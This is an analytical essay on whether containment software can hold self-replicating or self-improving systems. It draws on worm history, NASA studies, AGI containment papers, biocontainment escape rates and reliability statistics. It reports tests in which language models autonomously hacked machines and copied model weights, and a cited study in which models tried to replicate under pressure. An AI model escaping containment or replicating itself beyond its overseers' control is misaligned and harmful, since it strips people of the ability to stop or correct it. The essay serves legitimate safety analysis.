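# Can Control Software Be Reliable Enough to Contain Self-Replicating or Self-Improving Systems?

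## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

Software containment means using one program to limit what another program can do. A web browser contains the code on a page by keeping it away from the files on the user's disk. Laboratories contain computer viruses so that researchers can watch them run. The harder question is whether people can build software reliable enough to contain a system that can copy or change itself.

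The *controlled system* is the program or machine that copies or changes itself. The *controller* is software that sits between the controlled system and everything else, including other computers, bank accounts, factories and people, and decides which of the system's actions take effect. Someone has also set a limit, such as "at most fifty copies" or "no contact with any computer outside this building". *Containment* means that every effect of the controlled system stays within that limit. The controller has to let some actions through and stop the rest for as long as the controlled system runs, but it does not have to make the system useful or well behaved.

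### Copying, changing and second chances

A self-replicating program can get out of control through sheer numbers, without any intelligence. *The "Worm" Programs* (1982) describes a program that Shoch and Hupp wrote at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. It spread across idle office computers, one segment to a machine, and replaced any segment that died. One night they left a small worm running on a few machines, and by morning dozens had crashed. When a machine was restarted, the worm spread to it and crashed it again, and some of the computers were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp guessed that a copy of the program had been corrupted on its way between machines, so every new segment died on starting and the worm kept trying to replace it. They stopped the worm with a command they had built in beforehand, a special packet that told every segment to halt, but were left with 100 dead machines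 around the building. They later added a separate "worm watcher" program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down a worm that grew past certain limits.

A system that rewrites its own code poses a different difficulty, as does a machine-learning system that retrains itself by adjusting the numbers it uses to compute its behaviour. Even if there is only ever one copy, the program running on Friday is no longer the one engineers tested on Monday, so their findings may not hold.

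Self-replication and self-improvement can combine. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), from a 1980 NASA summer study, pointed out that copies suited to new surroundings will differ from their parents. If one machine happens to focus on reproducing and neglects its other work, its descendants will share the trait and may soon dominate the population, even if nobody programs that outcome.

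After most software failures, somebody can restart the program and a programmer can fix the bug. Failures of containment can be worse, because repairing the controller affects only the systems still under its control. Copies that escaped keep running, and if they can make more copies, removing most of them achieves little. The NASA team had this worry about replicating machines of roughly a hundred kilograms to ten tonnes, whose multiplication "may be difficult to stop" once it has begun. Shoch and Hupp recovered because every segment of their worm still responded to the stop command. If the worm had overwritten the code that received that command, it would have kept running. An escape is not always permanent, since copies need computers to run on and owners can switch those off, but nobody can count on being able to reverse one.

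### Faults and failures in a small filter

A program's *specification* is the statement of what it should do. For example, a filter that lets the programs on a computer contact only the addresses on a list has a one-sentence specification: the filter allows a connection if the destination is on the list and blocks it otherwise.

Suppose the programmer wrote code that compares only the first twenty characters of each address. An unlisted address that shares its first twenty characters with a listed one will then get through. The bad line of code is a *fault*, and because it departs from the specification, the mistake is a *coding error*. A *failure* is an event, such as the filter allowing a connection it should have stopped. The fault can lie in the code for years without causing a failure if no program requests an address that exposes it. How often the software fails therefore depends on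 what the controlled system tries to do as well as on the code, and a long record without failures may only show that nothing has yet triggered a fault.

Suppose that line is fixed, so that the filter does exactly what its specification says. One of the listed addresses belongs to a website where anybody can post files. A program behind the filter posts a company's customer records there, and a stranger downloads them. The filter worked as specified, but its designers needed "no private data gets out" and wrote "no contact with unlisted addresses". The gap between the two is a *specification error*, a term that covers what a specification omits as well as what it gets wrong. This is a current issue in commercial products. Cornelißen (2026) warns in a section heading of *Agenten-Sandbox*, a German guide to the restrictions built into current AI programming tools, that a list of permitted domains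 does not control content. A mathematical proof that the code meets its specification would rule out the twenty-character mistake, but it would not prevent this leak.

The filter also depends on things outside itself. The operating system has to send every connection through it, a lookup service has to turn names into the right numerical addresses, and the processor has to execute instructions as its manual describes. A safeguard's *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the safeguard to hold but that nobody has proved correct. These parts are called trusted because the safeguard relies on them, even if they are unreliable.

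### Off-switches and missile shields

The NASA team of 1980 asked a similar question: could an engineer build an off-switch into a replicating machine that the machine could not defeat by reprogramming or physically rebuilding itself? For the factories they had in mind, they thought simple controls would be enough, such as a counter in the copying instructions that ends replication after a set number of generations and a radio signal from Earth that cuts the main power. For cleverer machines, they asked what the simplest machine would be that could find and disable such a switch. They reached no firm conclusion, but listed four abilities it would need: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing programs, and reconfiguring its own parts. A machine that lacked any one of these probably could not disable the switch. This is less reassuring now than it was in 1980, because automatic programming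 was then a research topic and is now a commercial product.

Von Tiesenhausen (1982) was more pessimistic about the engineering in another NASA document of the period, *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*. He described what the control system of a replicating factory would have to do, including stopping growth at the planned capacity and reprogramming units that had copied incorrectly. He expected the system to be more complex than any artificial system yet conceived. But he was describing software that runs the factory. A controller that only enforces a limit has a far smaller job, and much of the optimism about containment depends on keeping that job small.

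The best-known early argument against trusting software came from missile defence. In June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of military aircraft software, resigned from a panel advising the US Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars") on computing. In eight short essays submitted with his resignation letter, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody would ever have good reason to believe that the system's software worked.

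Parnas's argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Continuous mathematics describes most mechanical and electrical systems, so a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, and an engineer who checks that the parts stay within their normal range can rule out surprises. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and changing one digit can completely change what it does. Two successful tests therefore don't guarantee that a case between them will work. In practice, Parnas wrote, software becomes reliable because people use it, watch it fail and fix it. This would not be possible with the missile shield, because its designers could not test it under realistic conditions, the war would be too short for debugging, and the enemy could change how its missiles and decoys behaved when it attacked.

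Like the missile shield, a controller for a self-modifying system would face an unknown opponent and lack time for repairs. Realistic testing is also a problem, though here because the test itself may be dangerous. The comparison fails on size. The missile shield would have been the largest software project anyone had attempted, and Parnas tied its difficulty to its size, the number of parts that people would modify separately, and the number of interfaces between them. He accepted that people could prove small programs correct, although the proofs he had seen covered well under 500 lines. Proof methods have improved greatly since then, so that limit should no longer carry much weight. His objection that "the specification itself might be wrong or incomplete", even with a proof, has held up better. For the missile shield, nobody knew enough to write a specification they could trust.

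John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, answered in notes titled *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex programs from being verified. He limited the claim to the computing and offered no opinion on the radars or the weapons. As a reply to Parnas, this is true but somewhat beside the point, because Parnas had claimed that nobody could come to *know* they had a correct program under the conditions of this project, not that such a program was impossible.

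K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about molecular-scale machinery, was more hopeful about both replicating machines and AI. Drexler proposed redundancy, which means using several components where one would do, so that a single breakdown causes no harm. Because identical copies share their designers' mistakes, he also called for design diversity, in which different teams build the components in different ways. Suppose that three controllers each miss a forbidden action once in a thousand times, and that any one of them can block it. If they miss independently, all three will miss the same action once in a billion times. This result depends on the failures being independent. Parnas had said that he had never seen fault-tolerant software succeed without certain conditions, including statistically independent failures, and researchers have since run experiments to test whether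 separately written programs fail independently.

### Containers for AI

Thirty years later the problem came up again, with AI as the controlled system. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) starts with a circular problem in testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person across most mental tasks. Researchers who build an AGI will want to test it before they trust it, but the test may be unsafe if the AGI is good at finding security holes, and they can only find out whether it is by testing it. So they need a container, which is software around the AGI that stops it from breaking the conditions its developers rely on.

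Those conditions require the container to block the internet and every other channel that the developers did not intend, even radio interference from the circuits. It has to protect logs and debugging tools from tampering, so that researchers see what the system really did. Babcock and colleagues also asked for alarms that the AGI cannot remove, runs that researchers can repeat exactly, a clean reset of the hardware afterwards, and separation between experiments. No available software met all these requirements, but they believed that engineers could build a container that did, mostly from existing techniques arranged in layers. An attacker would have to break the inner layers before reaching the outer ones. Detectors would watch for the first break and give the developers time to shut the system down.

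They worried as much about the burden of containment as about its feasibility. They called containment "light" if it was about as much trouble as adopting a software library, and "heavy" if it severely hampered the work, for example by letting the AGI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They thought light containment was enough for the research of 2016, but unlikely to be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves.

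In their follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) were more sober about the available tools. They searched a public database for security flaws in common sandboxes (restricted environments for running untrusted programs) and virtual machines (which simulate a whole computer inside another). Every major product they looked at had a critical flaw that was discovered in the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more would be found. They saw no reason to think that any of these products would hold a smarter-than-human system. They also conceded that containment is not a long-term solution. It lets researchers test and develop an AI until the AI has safety properties of its own.

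### Two starting positions

By this point the literature contains two answers. One is that careful engineering plus proof can be enough to contain such systems, provided that the controller stays small. The address filter supports this answer because it works without a theory of what the programs behind it are doing. It compares a destination with a list, and the comparison is the same however capable the program that made the request. A controller built this way might be short enough for people to prove every line of it. Parnas's argument from size would then lose its force. The flaws that Babcock and colleagues found would also be weaker evidence against containment than they seem, because they were in large commercial products that nobody had designed for this purpose.

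The other answer is that no software has earned that degree of trust. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, one of the sceptics whom Babcock and colleagues quote, held a strong version of this view. He thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run, a claim about what sufficient intelligence can do that is hard to test in advance. A more modest version applies even without superintelligence. A controller is a program, people make mistakes in programs and in specifications, and there may be no second chance to get this one right. The 2017 guidelines also note that AI systems need graphics processors, whose driver software is complicated and requires deep access to the hardware, so even a short controller that has been proved correct may depend on a very large system that must also be trusted.

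Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, planned around the second answer. He modelled containment on the layered defences of a nuclear power plant and made preventing self-improvement the main tool, but still expected containment to fail eventually. He advised using the system rarely. If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90 percent. This calculation holds as long as the risk stays the same from one use to the next. That assumption is hard to justify for a system that modifies itself, which is presumably why Turchin wants to prevent self-improvement.

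Until recently, all this concerned machines that did not exist. Now AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by writing and running programs, routinely work inside software sandboxes. According to Cornelißen's guide of October 2026, the widely used programming agents Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each have one built in. Docker sells isolated environments that give each agent a small virtual machine, and InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a hosted version in which the hardware helps to enforce the separation. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released three prototypes that combine the address filter with a list of folders, so that every command an agent issues can access only the network hosts and folders its user has allowed. These agents do not ordinarily replicate or retrain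 themselves, but they can write and run code, which a program would need to do either. People who leave an agent working overnight are already relying on a controller, usually without knowing how often it fails.

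## How reliable must a controller be when the system can copy itself?

How often a controller may fail depends on how many copies there are to hold. Suppose a program copies itself once a day and every copy does the same. After 20 doublings there are 2²⁰ copies, or about 1.05 million. Give each one its own controller, and let p be the chance that a given copy gets past its controller at some point in its life. If what happens to one copy has no bearing on the others, all N of them stay inside with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one escapes is

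1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a controller loses one copy in a million (p = 10⁻⁶), the chance of at least one escape among 1.05 million copies is about 65 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent requires a p of about 10⁻⁸. When the total risk is small, it is roughly p times the number of copies, so each doubling of the population halves the p that designers can allow. Ten more doublings would lower the allowable p to about 10⁻¹¹.

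These figures treat a copy's whole life as one trial, so they don't account for how long it runs. If the population stops growing at 1.05 million copies and runs for a year, it accumulates about 380 million copy-days. Keeping the total risk of escape to 1 percent then requires a rate of no more than about 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ escapes per copy per day. That is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹² per hour, roughly a thousand times stricter than the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour that aviation authorities set for an airliner's most dangerous failures.

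The same formula shows how much limiting the number of copies helps. With only fifty copies, a p of 1 in 5,000 is enough to keep the total risk at 1 percent. A cap of fifty therefore reduces the total risk as much as making the controller 20,000 times more reliable would. But somebody has to enforce the cap, and it only helps if it is more dependable than the rest of the controller.

### Flaws that every controller shares

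Independence is a fair assumption for some failures, such as a worn-out disk in one computer. It is a poor one for software faults, because a million identical controllers all have the same mistake on the same line. A *common-cause failure* is one flaw that defeats several copies or safeguards together. Let q be the chance that the controllers share a fatal flaw, meaning one that will let something out, and let p now cover only the failures peculiar to a single controller. The total risk becomes

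q + (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

The second term is never negative, so the total cannot fall below q. If q is 1 percent, a p of 10⁻⁸ gives a total of about 2 percent. Reducing p ten-thousandfold, to 10⁻¹², lowers the total only to about 1 percent.

A shared flaw matters when there are many copies, even if hardly any copy would trigger it. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the flaw. A trial with a hundred copies would almost certainly not reveal it. Among 1.05 million copies, about ten would trigger it, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 36,000. In a large enough population, then, q is close to the probability that the flaw exists.

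Sharing does have one advantage. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping, all of it from a single flaw that frees either every copy or none. The chance of any escape is then one in a million, rather than the 65 percent it would be if copies escaped independently, but an escape would release a million copies at once. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of an escape and badly understates how many copies could get out.

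### Escape rates in microbes

Microbiologists have been containing self-replicating systems for decades. A common safeguard is to make a microbe dependent on a nutrient it cannot produce, so that it dies outside the laboratory. Microbiologists also measure how often containment fails. The review *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* defines the *escape frequency* as the probability that an organism gets around its containment. Researchers usually estimate it by counting escaped mutants among a known number of cells.

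The US figure comes from the genetic research guidelines of NIH (2024), the federal medical research agency. They define a "high level" of biological containment as an escape rate below 1 in 10⁸ under laboratory conditions designed to represent the natural environment. That matches the requirement for a million programs, but bacteria and yeast are far more numerous. *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch* points out that a single millilitre of dense culture can hold 10⁸ cells, which makes the threshold far too weak for industrial use. At exactly 1 in 10⁸, the formula above gives that millilitre a 63 percent chance of at least one escape.

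The best escape rates are much lower than the guideline. In *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design* (2015), Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues started with *E. coli* that had an altered genetic code. They redesigned enzymes that the bacteria need to live, so that the enzymes would fold properly only if they contained an artificial amino acid called bipA. On plates without bipA, their best strains produced no colonies in 14 days, with a detection limit of 2.2 × 10⁻¹² escapes per cell.

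A detection limit is one divided by the number of cells tested, so this one means that about 450 billion cells produced no survivors. The true rate may still be above zero. A smaller experiment supports only a weaker claim, even if the safeguard is just as good. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports escape frequencies from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for its 18 strains, but most of these were at the detection limit, so the strains may be much safer than the experiment could show.

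The length of the test matters too. An earlier strain from Mandell and colleagues, with two redesigned enzymes, showed no growth for 72 hours, but colonies appeared between the fourth and seventh days.

The team sequenced three of these late escapees and found the same gene, *lon*, disrupted in all of them. The gene makes a protein that destroys misfolded proteins. Without it, badly folded enzymes containing an ordinary amino acid apparently lasted long enough to keep the cell alive. Deleting *lon* on purpose produced escapees from both single-enzyme strains and from the combined strain. The two seemingly separate safeguards both depended on the cell's system for destroying misfolded proteins, which nobody had counted as part of the containment. In software terms, that system belonged to the trusted base. The team made its best strains by changing the bacteria further to close this escape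 route.

Mandell and colleagues also tested a more conventional safeguard. Bacteria that depended on one natural nutrient had an escape frequency of 8.97 × 10⁻⁹. Adding a dependence on a second nutrient barely changed this, to 8.79 × 10⁻⁹, although the odds of escaping two independent safeguards should have multiplied. Both frequencies are below 1 in 10⁸, yet bacteria with this kind of safeguard grew exponentially in a rich broth containing the remains of dead *E. coli*, because the broth supplied the nutrients they lacked. An escape frequency therefore describes an organism in a particular environment, and a test on a clean plate may poorly predict escape in the places where the organism might end up.

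### After the first escape

Once a copy is running on a computer in another building, it sends its messages over that computer's network connection, so they no longer pass through the original controller. The controller may still work perfectly on the copies that remain, but if its rule was "at most fifty copies", its count is now wrong because it omits the copies outside. From then on, p is irrelevant to those copies, and their number depends on how quickly they multiply and how quickly people remove them.

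A *branching process* is a simple mathematical model of how escaped copies multiply. It divides time into rounds. Each escaped copy has probability d of being removed in a given round. If it isn't removed, it makes one new copy, leaving two. One copy therefore becomes an average of m = 2(1 − d) copies after one round and mᵏ after k rounds.

If d is 0.6, then m is 0.8, and the expected number after ten rounds is about 0.1. If d is 0.4, then m is 1.2, and the expected number after twenty rounds is 38. The dividing line is m = 1. At or below it, an escaped line is certain to die out eventually. Above it, the outcome depends on luck in the early rounds, when there are only a few copies. The chance s that the line dies out satisfies

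s = d + (1 − d)s²

because either someone removes the first copy straight away, or it doubles and both of the resulting lines die out. For m above 1, the answer is s = d/(1 − d). With d at 0.4 that comes to two-thirds, so a single escape has a one-in-three chance of growing without end. Ten separate escapes have a 98 percent chance that at least one does.

This changes what the controller has to achieve, but not gradually. If a third of escapes lead to runaway growth, designers who fear only that outcome can accept a p about three times higher than before, which is a small gain. If people outside can hold m below 1, occasional escapes become tolerable. Improving removal enough to bring m below 1 therefore helps far more than a small improvement that leaves m on the same side of 1.

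Some of Mandell and colleagues' bacteria competed poorly after escaping containment. The researchers mixed escapees with *E. coli* that had never needed bipA, starting with a hundred escapees for each ordinary cell. Within eight hours the ordinary bacteria had overtaken escapees from the two-enzyme strain, but escapees from a weaker, single-enzyme strain kept expanding. Software offers less of this protection, because an exact copy of a program runs as well as the original if it has the same hardware.

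The model is crude because it puts no limit on the supply of new computers and holds d constant. In practice, removal is rare until someone notices the problem, after which it speeds up.

### Limits that travel with the copies

One response is to build the limit into the replicator, so that every copy carries it. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, did this with the worm that spread across the Internet on 2 November 1988. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) reports that the worm hit at least one in 20 Internet computers. The worm had a rule against duplicate infections. A new copy looked for another copy already running on the same machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers, and the loser marked itself to quit.

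Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their machines falsely report that they already had it. Citing court documents, eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* reports that he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer. The code reconstructed from the worm works a little differently. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) reports that one worm in seven skipped the check altogether and became "immortal", meaning that it never again took part in thinning out the copies.

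If seventy worms arrive at a machine under this rule, ten of them on average are immortal. Exempting only one copy in seven slows the accumulation, but immortal copies still build up without limit as more worms arrive.

In *A Tour of the Worm*, Seeley found other weaknesses in the worm's population control scheme. A new worm tried to infect at least one other computer before it checked for duplicates. A worm that lost the draw could not exit until it had made enough progress guessing passwords. New worms inherited no record of which machines their parents had infected, so they attacked those machines again. If anything went wrong during the exchange of numbers, the new worm kept running and never took part in population control again. At the University of Utah, the computer science department's main machine was unusable 77 minutes after it was infected.

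Morris deliberately exempted one worm in seven from the population limit to protect the worm against administrators. The exemption worked as he intended, but it weakened the limit. Fixing bugs in the code would not have removed the conflict between protecting the worm and limiting its population.

In Ralph Merkle's *broadcast architecture*, a design for machines that build things molecule by molecule, the constructors hold no plans. One central computer sends out each step, such as an order to move an arm one nanometre to the left, and the constructors carry it out. Copying stops when the broadcast stops. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) contrast this design with living things and the NASA lunar factory, where every replicator carries a full set of plans. They call the broadcast design "inherently safe" because a constructor cannot function by itself, particularly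 when the central computer is large and under direct human control.

A broadcast constructor has to keep receiving instructions to continue replicating, unlike Morris's worm, which had to receive something to stop. A lost or garbled message is therefore likely to end replication rather than free a copy from control, so many failures of individual machines are harmless. The danger moves to the central computer, because a wrong instruction from it reaches every constructor at once. In the earlier notation, the design lowers p and leaves q in one place. It also relies on constructors never gaining the ability to store instructions or obey another transmitter. The bacteria that found their missing nutrient among dead cells show how this kind of dependence can fail.

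### What an AI copy needs

A working copy of a language model needs all of the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. It also needs the software that runs the model and, to act as an agent, the program (or "harness") that turns the model's output into commands. All of this must be on a computer that has suitable processors and that the copy can get into and keep using.

Companies that keep their model weights on their own servers already have something close to a broadcast architecture. An agent on a customer's laptop gets every decision from the server and can do nothing if the server stops responding. An *open-weight* model doesn't have this dependence, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own hardware.

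The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, found that models were improving at several of the skills needed for self-replication, but only in controlled and simplified environments. Success rates in the institute's tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources.

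In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence from start to finish. A run counted as a success if the new copy was answering requests on another machine at the end. Claude and GPT models cannot copy their own weights, so in these tests they copied an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead. The Qwen models copied themselves. The published rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers some of them a good deal:

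| Model | Successes, refusals left out | Successes, refusals counted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

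Each target computer had a single simple weakness and no defences, so the rates are weak evidence about well-protected machines. However, the newest model in the table dates from March 2026, and the rates rose steeply within each company's models in less than a year.

Air and colleagues also showed that copies can make copies. Starting from one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B produced a chain of three successive copies on machines in different countries, each made by the one before, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the second link succeeded in only 9 percent of runs and the third in only 6 percent. Even at low success rates, copies can spread if each can try often enough. The threshold in the branching model is an average of one new copy made by each copy before somebody removes it. Reaching that threshold takes six attempts per copy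 at a 19 percent success rate, or seventeen at 6 percent.

After a transfer, the new copy had the full weights and ran on the new machine without outside help. This process does not copy the original machine's controller. Developers could build a limit into the harness, but it would last only as long as each copy reproduced it faithfully, as with Morris's duplicate check.

All these tests measured whether models can replicate when told to. Transformer reports that AISI had no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. However, Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure, and over half of the models tried to replicate. A low inclination to escape would reduce p, but only by a factor of ten if one copy in ten tries.

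### Can a second line of defence relax the requirement?

The online essay *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that people will depend on AI more than on any earlier technology, so they should demand more reliability than any earlier technology has achieved. It also argues that an optimistic argument that holds in most situations is not enough, because AI will eventually encounter every situation. Although the essay is about AI in general, this point applies directly to controllers, since the formula gives the same result for a replicating system as N grows. A reader commenting on the essay estimates that self-driving cars show neural networks can reach about "six nines" of reliability with enough work, or one failure in a million. With a million copies, that failure rate gives a 65 percent chance of escape.

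Another comment on the same page argues that containment need not depend entirely on the first barrier. Nuclear engineers shape the floor under some reactors so that a molten core will spread out and stop reacting, even though they have many systems to prevent a meltdown. By analogy, people should assume that an AI will occasionally escape, and should keep a fallback simple enough to work when one does. If a dangerous AI needs special hardware that gives off detectable heat, governments could record and inspect all large computing clusters and be ready to disconnect any that an escaped AI had taken over.

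The arithmetic supports this reply. If the fallback stops 99 escapes in 100 and fails independently of the controller, keeping the total risk for a million copies to 1 percent requires a p of 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁸. A shortage of suitable computers would also help by slowing and eventually stopping growth.

How much this helps depends on how much hardware the model needs. In tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single graphics processor, so an inspector of large clusters would never see it. The plan suits systems that need a lot of hardware, which may well include the most capable ones, but it does little about small models that can already copy themselves under easy conditions.

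Speed is the other difficulty. Spafford recounts that in 1988 programmers at Berkeley had interim measures against the worm in less than twelve hours, which was quick. But Seeley found that worms could completely occupy a machine within an hour or two of infection. Some sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which slowed the spread of instructions for stopping the worm, and one early warning took almost two days to arrive. The chain of AI copies took about 54 minutes per link. If every copy replicated at that pace, a twelve-hour response would allow 13 doublings, or about 8,000 copies. Real growth would be slower, since most attempts fail and vulnerable machines with the right processors are scarce, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how soon detection has to come.

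Deleting copies after they escape also helps only when the harm depends on how many copies there are. If the limit is "no contact with any computer outside this building", the first escape breaks it, so the controller needs the full 10⁻⁸ however quickly somebody deletes the copy.

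## Can testing or redundancy demonstrate that reliability?

The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) requirement that catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems be "extremely improbable". According to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the FAA means that nobody should expect such a failure even once in the life of the whole fleet of that model. In practice, engineers read this as no more than one failure per billion hours. That rate fits the definition, because if 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours and has about a 9 percent chance of ever having such a failure.

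### How long a test would take

The most direct evidence for such a rate would be a long run without failures. Assume that the software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that the test uses the same mix of inputs as real service. The chance that the software runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). To rule out a rate of 10⁻⁹ or worse with 99 percent confidence, testers need a run so long that software with that rate would survive it only one time in a hundred:

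e^(−λt) = 0.01, so t = ln(100) / λ ≈ 4.6 / 10⁻⁹ = 4.6 billion hours

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the general rule that demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻ˣ per hour takes 4.6 × 10ˣ failure-free hours at 99 percent confidence, or 3 × 10ˣ at 95 percent. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is about 525,000 years at 99 percent or 340,000 years at 95 percent. The rate worked out earlier for a million copies running for a year, 1.1 × 10⁻¹² per hour, would take about 480 million years at 99 percent.

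In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered ways to shorten testing, such as running many copies at once. For flight software allowed a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they put the expected wait for the first failure at 1.14 million years with one test system and 114 years with 10,000. They thought the cost would rarely allow more than ten systems.

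Another way to shorten testing of the final version is to predict its failure rate from the effect of earlier fixes. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault and repeat, and the program usually fails less and less often. A *reliability-growth model* fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six recorded stages, and the fitted curve implied that each fix divided the failure rate by about four.

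At ten inputs a second, the flight target means a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the curve reaches after 23 fixes. After 22 fixes, the program would fail only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that must be fixed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the curve holds far beyond the data.

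Ladkin and Littlewood name two canonical papers on the subject. One is Butler and Finelli's, and the other is by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, from the same year. Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem as Bayesians, asking what an assessor should believe after a long run without failures, given what the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

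t / (t + s)

So a program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of getting through the next year. On the same starting assumption, the assessor again needs 4.6 billion hours of failure-free operation to be 99 percent sure that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

An assessor who starts out more confident needs less testing. If that initial confidence is equivalent to b hours of failure-free running, then after t hours of testing without failure, the chance of running another s hours without failure is (b + t) / (b + t + s). But if b is a billion hours, a year of testing adds only 8,766 hours and barely changes the result. The assessor still has to justify nearly all of that confidence by something other than the test.

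### Targets that testing can reach

The same arithmetic is more encouraging at lower targets. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should estimate software reliability wherever they can, because otherwise they may improve the wrong part of a system. His example is a system that fails if component C fails, or if a piece of software and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and the backup with probability 10⁻². Engineers who assume that the software almost never fails will work on C. But if the lowest failure probability they can justify for the software is 10⁻², it and its backup will fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times C's figure, so they should work on that pair first. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough for this decision.

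Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, thought a target of 10⁻⁶ failures per test was practical. Demonstrating it with 99 percent confidence takes 4.61 million failure-free tests. His team's system ran and checked 320 tests a second on each processor core, so one core could finish in about four hours. Ladkin and Littlewood's table for software that acts on demand covers easier targets, from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁴, the hardest of which requires only 46,000 failure-free demands. Ashmore was less hopeful about software that runs continuously, because a target of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour would require 4.61 million hours of testing.

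A controller that only checks requests is closer to the on-demand kind. Suppose each copy makes 1,000 requests in its life. To keep the chance of escape at 10⁻⁸ per copy, the probability of failure can be no more than about 10⁻¹¹ per request, and 4.6 × 10¹¹ failure-free tests would support that. At Ashmore's speed, 1,000 cores would finish in 17 days. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing can establish very high reliability for a program that receives few inputs and runs much faster in tests than in service, but flight software is not like that. For a small, simple controller, then, the number of tests may not be the main obstacle.

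The assumptions behind the numbers are a bigger problem. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the test, not just a similar one. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the test but occasionally occurs in service, the software will keep failing even though it passed the test without a failure. Testers must also detect every failure and know what the software depends on. In one case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

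Testers cannot sample in advance the requests a self-modifying system will make after it changes. If the system searches for weaknesses, it will seek out the rare inputs that a random test is likely to miss.

### Several versions and a vote

If testers cannot show that one program meets the target, perhaps three ordinary programs can meet it together. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, every version runs on each input, and the system takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails with probability p, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together with probability

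3p² − 2p³

When p is 10⁻⁶, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹². Drexler's case for design diversity relied on the same kind of multiplication.

Butler and Finelli showed how much a redundant system's reliability depends on its versions failing independently. A system that runs three such versions once a second has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in a given hour if their failures are independent. If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent.

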